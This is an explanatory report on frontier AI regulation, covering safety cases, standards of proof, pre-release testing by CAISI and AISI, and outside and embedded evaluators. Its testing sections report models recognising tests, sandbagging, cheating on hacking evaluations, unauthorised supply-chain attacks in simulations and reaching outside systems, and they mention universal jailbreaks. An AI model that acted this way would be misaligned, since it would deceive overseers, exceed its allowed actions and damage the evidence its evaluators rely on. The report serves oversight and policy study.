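Either sub-claim would be enough if it were certain. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first is wrong. If the second would also be wrong in one in ten of those cases, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. But if the same weakness undermines both, such as a testing team that knows little biology, the second might be wrong in half of those cases, and the chance rises to 5 percent. A reviewer should therefore look for assumptions that the two sub-claims share. If someone stole the weights, the second sub-claim would fail immediately, because the thief could run the model without the developer's filters.

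As models improve, developers will find the first sub-claim harder to defend and will have to rely more on the second. Anthropic expects the same change in arguments about sabotage by AI. A developer could at first argue that its model cannot carry out sabotage, but would later need restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive. Anthropic's policy also says that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated it.

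No AI law yet requires a safety case by name. The Code comes close by requiring developers to give a detailed justification and state the conditions under which it would fail. Anthropic's policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but the company does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals do not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists what Anthropic promises unconditionally, such as keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

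### Three standards of proof

The same documents can serve very different legal standards. The lightest standard, which is the core of SB 53 and RAISE, requires a developer to follow its own published plan. The state has to show that the developer departed from the plan or made a materially false statement about it, though California excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A careful company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little, so the standard gives companies a reason to write modest or vague plans.

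Under a duty of reasonable care, a court or regulator compares the developer's conduct with what a sensible developer would have done, rather than with the developer's own plan. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless, usually after the harm has occurred. The Senate draft that Reuters described would shift part of that burden to the developer. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings, where the legislature says that safety will partly depend on it.

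The most demanding standard requires the developer to show before release that risk is below a set level. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer has to wait. The EU Code has this structure, except that the developer sets the level. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

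Reasonable care and a risk limit can require different things. Suppose a model has a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $200 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2 in 10,000. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm, half its cost, so a company could argue that reasonable care does not require it. If the legal limit were 2 in 10,000, the company would have to buy the safeguard or withhold the model. But once the risk was at the limit, a limit alone would let the company turn down a $1 million safeguard that prevented another $100 million of expected harm, which reasonable care would almost certainly require. A law that used both standards would close both gaps.

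Who carries the burden of proof matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra had crossed the threshold, it tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements, in effect putting the burden on itself. Under a rule that developers must follow their own plans, a developer would have to take these steps only if its plan required them.

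Plans can also omit the hardest cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. By 18 August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why the limit is rarely a number

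Aviation and nuclear power have numerical safety targets. Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

Engineers judge an airliner's safety by combining what they know about its parts, rather than by testing it for a billion hours. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers have no comparable failure records, and their models change every few months. Their safeguards are also not independent, since a single trick may get past both a model's refusals and the filter on its answers.

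Testing alone cannot show that a safeguard will stop every attack. If *n* independent attempts to break it all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of such attempts would succeed. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 attempts without a success. Even at that rate, a million attempts a year could produce ten successes. The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, but attackers learn from failure and share what works.

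Anthropic ran into a related problem with its first policy, which called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 it reported that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. A precise legal limit would currently give a false impression of accuracy. Rough ranges are still useful because, with them, readers can see when two experts who both call a risk "moderate" disagree by a factor of 100.

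### Paperwork or safety?

Critics can reasonably object that these duties will produce documents without making AI safer. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

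AI developers could easily do the same. METR (2025) published a free template for a framework based mainly on the Code, with sample language and sections to fill in. The template saves small companies work, but it also makes it easy to produce a document that looks right. OpenAI (2026) released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those rules. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as the legally required plan, OpenAI could weaken the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

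Supporters reply that a written claim gives outsiders something to check. When Anthropic compared its conduct with its first policy, it found that some tests had been three days late and that others had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Without a written rule, nobody could have called these shortfalls. But they were small, and the company chose to disclose them, so the disclosure is weak evidence that it would report a serious failure.

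Some paperwork is also much harder to fake. A general description of a company's "approach" commits it to almost nothing, but a forecast of when its models will reach the next danger tier can turn out wrong, random samples can contradict a favourable summary, and a stated condition for withdrawing the justification can be met. The Code requires all three, while SB 53 and RAISE require none. Experts still have to read these documents, and the specialists who led the chapter's drafting asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site.

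## How models are tested before release, and what tests can show

Developers test their frontier models before release, and two public bodies also test them with the developers' consent. These are CAISI in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI had carried out several pre-deployment tests by October 2024. Private auditors do similar work.

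### From handover to result

The developer first decides which version of the model to give outside testers. Training often continues until shortly before release, so testers usually get a snapshot, a copy of the model from a particular day. In 2025, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would act against its users' intentions. The results apply only to the snapshot, since further training or new tools could make the released version behave differently.

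Ideally, testers get both the product as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters, and a version with these safeguards switched off. The second version is useful because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to explain it.

Testers also need to know how deep their access goes. At the shallowest level, they send the model requests and read its answers. With more access, they can read its intermediate reasoning, train it further or examine its weights. Deeper access makes hidden abilities easier to find but creates more ways for trade secrets or the weights to leak. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drew up a matrix of the security risks of each type of access. A law that requires "access" without specifying the type would let the developer choose the shallowest kind.

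Testers measure what the model can do with the safeguards off. One of AISI's test sets has 70 short hacking tasks. For a recent comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model has to carry out an attack in several stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these from start to finish. An average success rate can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can keep trying. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of attempts, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

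Testers prefer questions the developer has never seen, since public ones may be in a model's training data and the model may have memorised the answers. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it used nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and natural science, and withheld two of them from developers. The assessment came after the model's release, as did CAISI's reports on two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but testers can use the same methods before release.

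Testers then attack the safeguards, looking above all for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. The UK government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute (AISI) had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The safeguards were improving, though, and the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The hours of expert work needed give a rough idea of how much effort an attacker would have to make, but that figure can fall suddenly. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

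Other tests examine how a model behaves as an agent when nobody has asked it to do harm. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. A test of hacking skill could not have revealed this tendency, because a model may be able to attack software but never do so unasked.

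The developer normally sees the results first, and the public may get only a summary. A good report gives the uncertainty as well as the score. CAISI warned that its figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A model that solves half of 41 tasks could have a true success rate of roughly 35 to 65 percent. Independent testers can also correct a developer's account. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test CAISI wrote itself. The developer had overstated its model's ability, as companies tend to do in marketing. Outside tests are just as useful for dangerous abilities, which companies are tempted to understate.

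Developers most often respond to a test finding by fixing the problem. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's newly released ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A developer may also release the model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days after the limited one, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

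### The American scheme of June 2026

CAISI's testing agreements of May 2026 were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order of 2 June added a second channel, in which the national security agencies have the leading role. Under the official text in the Federal Register, it works as follows:

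1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency maintain a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition.
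3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

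The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the scheme. The NSA is a sensible choice for hacking tests because it knows of attacks and software flaws that outside experts have never seen. But the order does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

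Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, and it would probably mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House then decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI, which tests many of the same American models.

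A company that the White House did not brief would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. The public also cannot tell whether the government uses its 30 days for a serious examination or a quick look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the order, argues that people should have verifiable evidence about AI systems where possible, instead of having to trust institutions.

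### Senator Cantwell's alternative

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to do much more. Under the plan in the committee's press release *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (7 October 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, would write enforceable safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

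| | June 2026 scheme | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory, if Congress enacts it |
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; automated self-improvement; agents escaping from tests |
| Who sets the standard | The NSA's director, after consultation | NIST, with other agencies |
| Who tests | The government | The government and independent experts |
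| When | Up to 30 days before limited release | Before release and continually afterwards |
| Is the standard public? | No | Yes |
| Must the developer wait for a result? | No | Yes |

In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. This division is reasonable because only people with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified weapons information, and much of the research on deceptive models takes place in companies and non-profits.

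The framework has no legislative text yet, and Cantwell has not settled how the government would enforce it. It also depends on standards that do not exist for several of the dangers it lists, a weakness that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised in an earlier federal proposal. Still, the framework is a large and rapid shift for Cantwell, who earlier in 2026 co-sponsored a bill directing CAISI to develop voluntary testing standards. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027, and she is in line to chair the committee that would handle a mandatory version.

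### What 300 clean trials prove

The rule that *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n* comes from a short calculation. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to give dangerous help, and its safeguards hold every time. Let *p* be the true chance that they fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

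(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If safeguards don't fail in any of 300 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A rate just under 1 percent could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. With one failure in the 300 trials, the upper limit would be about 1.6 percent.

This calculation assumes that all million uses are requests like the ones in the test. If only one request in 10,000 is of that kind, a million ordinary uses include about 100 of them, and at the 1 percent limit about one would get through. That is an excellent record if the failure is a rude answer, but even one failure may be too many if it provides instructions that could start an epidemic.

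Independent trials are also hard to produce. Testers might reach 300 trials by writing 30 questions and rewording each one ten times. If a safeguard that stops one version of a question nearly always stops the other nine, the test provides only about 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 10 percent. A law that required a minimum number of trials without requiring variety would encourage this padding.

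### Do test scores predict harm?

A model's answers cause harm only if someone can act on them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to see how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

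Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks modelled the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that scientists commonly use in gene therapy.

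Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. It succeeded at growing cells 69 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the others, and a larger share of the group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

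Models' scores on written biology tests, where they had already beaten experts, greatly overstated how much AI would help a beginner in mid-2025. In the chat logs, models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, which helps explain the gap. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

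The trial is weaker evidence that the models were safe. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters, or it could have more than doubled it. A trained biologist might also gain more than a beginner, because a biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask the model again. And the models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in the trial.

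The trial also shows how long the best evidence takes to produce. If every participant had attended every session, it would have taken almost 24,000 hours of their time, and the results came out six months after the last session. No government could run such a trial within a 30-day window. Regulators could still use trials like this to calibrate faster tests, by checking which benchmark scores correspond to real help in a laboratory.

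Hacking tests probably predict harm better than biology questions do. A model can attack the same software in a test that it would attack outside, without needing a person to do physical work. Tests still differ from real attacks, since a simulated network may have no security staff to notice an intruder. But a model that scores well is close to being able to break into a real system, as several companies discovered when models under test reached outside systems.

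### How tests miss dangers

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

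The ability to recognise a test would be most dangerous in a model that deliberately hid its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In a contest run by AISI, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another tried ten methods of finding them. The second team could not reliably identify those models, although further training on correct answers did reveal the hidden abilities. This is a good reason to give testers enough access to train the model. Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor, so testers can rely less on a model's visible reasoning to detect sandbagging.

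A model's abilities can stay hidden without any deception if testers don't try hard enough to bring them out. Testers may write clumsy instructions, leave out a useful tool or stop the model too soon. AISI found that when it raised the limit on how much computing power an agent could use, the agent solved harder problems, and the pace of progress across frontier models also appeared different. A criminal group with a large budget could therefore get more out of a model than a government test did. Any report of a low score should include the computing limit, so that readers can judge whether the model was weak or the test used too little computing power.

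Tests can also overstate a model's skill when the model cheats. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some of its hacking exercises by searching the internet for the published solutions. By July 2026 AISI was finding some form of cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating also shows that the model will break a test's rules to reach a goal, so testers need to read the records of what it did as well as the final score.

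Short testing windows make these problems worse. A team with a week will run automated benchmarks and try a few attacks. With a month, it could build better tools for the model, follow up odd results and retest the safeguards after the developer repairs them. The June order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer can offer three days and still take part in the scheme.

Some dangers appear only when people find new uses for a model after release. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biology tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to those tools is less useful, and a test of the agent's knowledge of biology might not reveal the danger. Users can also undo safeguards. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but the protection might not survive further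 training by someone else.

### Should unreliable tests be mandatory?

These limits give opponents of a testing law a strong case. Officials might treat a pass as proof of safety, and the public might trust a model more than it should. A statute could also lock in methods that testers would otherwise soon replace. *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing testing systems.

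An imperfect test can still be informative. Suppose one frontier model in ten has a certain dangerous ability, and a test detects 80 percent of the models that have it but wrongly flags 5 percent of those that don't. A flagged model has a 64 percent chance of having the ability, which is ample reason to investigate further. A model that passes has a 2.3 percent chance, down from 10 percent, but that is still too high to call the model safe if the danger is an epidemic.

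A second, independent test would cut the 2.3 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the two tests shared a weakness, most of that gain would be lost, as with the two sub-claims of a safety case. Repeated testing therefore works best when different teams use different methods, which supports Cantwell's proposal to involve both government and private testers.

Voluntary tests have the same scientific weaknesses as mandatory ones, and the developer can also decide how much access to give and when to stop. A law can't improve the science by itself, but it can guarantee testers a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power and a minimum testing period. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release for the models that define the frontier, and for public investment in the science of testing. Britain's system is still voluntary, but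 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The limits of testing are therefore a better reason to add safety margins than to reject mandatory tests. If experience shows that, within six months of a model's release, users' own tools typically double the length of the hacking tasks it can complete, strict safeguards should apply once a model can complete tasks half the dangerous length in tests. The developer should also have to repeat the tests after a major update, or when someone discovers a better way to bring out a model's abilities. Repeating the tests helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, so the margin for such models has to be wider.

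## Outside evaluators and auditors

A law that requires testing must also specify who does it. The developer's own staff know the model best, and no outside team could replace them. But they work towards a release date, and their employer loses money if their findings delay it.

This pressure can distort results even if nobody lies. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to test for a dangerous ability, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of missing it. A team that picks one method in advance has that same 20 percent chance of missing the ability, but if it tries all five and reports the most reassuring result, a miss by any one method is enough, and the chance rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Outsiders with no stake in the release date have less reason to choose results this way, and they may notice things insiders overlook. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external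 testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for inviting them.

### Four ways to arrange an outside check

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an evaluator | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | The developer first, then the public if the developer agrees |
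| The government assigns a private evaluator | A public agency | Ideally a common pool funded by fees on developers | Whatever the law requires | The agency and the developer, with an edited version for the public |
| Government staff do the work | Nobody has to choose | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Now voluntary, though a law could require it | The agency and the developer, and sometimes the public |
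| Licensed private bodies compete for the work | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer | Whatever the licensing rules require | The private body, and the government when it checks that body |

Developers hire most of today's private evaluators themselves. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model and a version without safeguards, but its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays its assessors in money or subsidised computing power and never ties payment to the results. This removes the most direct pressure to report favourable results, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer. A bill by the New York state senator Andrew Gounardes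 would write the practice of developers hiring their own evaluators into law. The New York State Senate's text of the bill defines a verifier as anyone, other than an affiliate, whom a developer engages to check that it follows its own framework.

An evaluator assigned by a public agency gets more work by satisfying the agency, not the developer. But the agency could choose badly or send a hostile evaluator to a company that officials dislike. Developers would also have to show their secrets to people they had not chosen.

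Government staff have no client to please, and they can use classified information. But an agency has to compete with developers for specialists, and CAISI and Britain's AISI still rely on developers' consent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, which would make the centre harder for a future administration to close. Developers can also use both public and private testers. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their safety practices, lists the American and British institutes alongside METR and Apollo Research, another private evaluator.

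Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed the licensed version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete on price and the quality of their methods. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Officials would not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date, and private bodies could pay the salaries that specialists command.

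The main weakness is that the government must be able to tell good private regulators from lenient ones. Suppose a lenient regulator oversees five developers, each of which has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none causes one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so the regulator will probably have a perfect record. Developers may also prefer it because it requires less of them. Something similar happened with credit-rating agencies, which the issuers of securities choose and pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest rating to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. A government that licensed AI regulators would therefore have to check their work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests.

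### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which made four changes:

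1. A random draw determined which auditor each plant got.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one while still understating pollution under the old one, so their honesty depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them.

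Average emissions from plants in the new system also fell modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for private auditors can make regulation more effective. Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it cannot show how much each one contributed. A law that copied only the random assignment of auditors might achieve much less.

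The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, since an evaluator that depends on a developer for work has the same conflict of interest. Checking the evaluator is harder in AI because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas an engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. An agency could still rerun a sample of the tests, or plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it.

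Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act may contain only five companies. An evaluator that annoyed one of them could lose a fifth of its possible customers, which makes it even more important that developers do not choose their own evaluators. But random assignment would be of little use if only two or three evaluators were qualified.

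### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's experience suggests that a government can rely on private auditors if it corrects their incentives. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows the danger of a regulator relying on others so heavily that it no longer understands what they are checking.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing pays the employees who inspect its designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf. They have excellent access and know the aircraft well. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

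The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had known of problems but had not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Government employees can also give in to a company. The committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected.

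The crashes are a good argument for having enough government experts to question what delegates report, and for letting delegates report problems without going through the company's managers. Flying became much safer during decades when checks were delegated, so the crashes are a poor argument for having the government do every check. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals to whom manufacturers delegate this work.

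### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators normally see a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about them. Apollo points out that tests on a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the incident supports its argument.

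On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who have lasting, employee-like access to a developer. In his essay, he proposed that they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

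Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside some large banks as a precedent. But they work for the state, and a bank can't tell them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and could end the arrangement.

Anthropic has kept much of the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work and that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic could still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

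In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Part of the disagreement was about how Anthropic described its own evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. In the private report that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative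 description. The difference matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a sign of danger. Outsiders could not have noticed the difference without access to the private report.

The public still has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is much better than letting the company veto the conclusions, but other experts cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

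OpenAI has matched only part of this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounted:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it.
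- Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against the company and whether any model has tried to do so during internal use.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A great deal could still stay hidden under this rule, since employees are often the best source on whether managers ignore warnings.

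Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides what access each project needs, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access could follow a problem from one part of the company to another. Even limited projects can be worthwhile. In a three-week review with deep access, METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents, and OpenAI made changes to fix some of them.

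Embedded evaluators share offices with a company's staff and may hope to work there one day, so they could become too close to the company, as Boeing's delegated employees did. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A law could also bar them from taking a job there for a year or two afterward and require them to report serious problems directly to the government. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

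### Audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. The July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan requires every "large" developer to hire an auditor once a year to determine whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days.

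The yearly audit cannot establish that a framework is good enough, because a company that follows a weak one will pass. "Very large" developers also have to hire a licensed body, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the framework is adequate. Its assessment also covers internal use. To get a licence, an organisation has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will assess developers. King supports this approach because it uses private expertise and avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

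The verifier reports at least every six months, and the government receives the report at the same time as the developer. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order.

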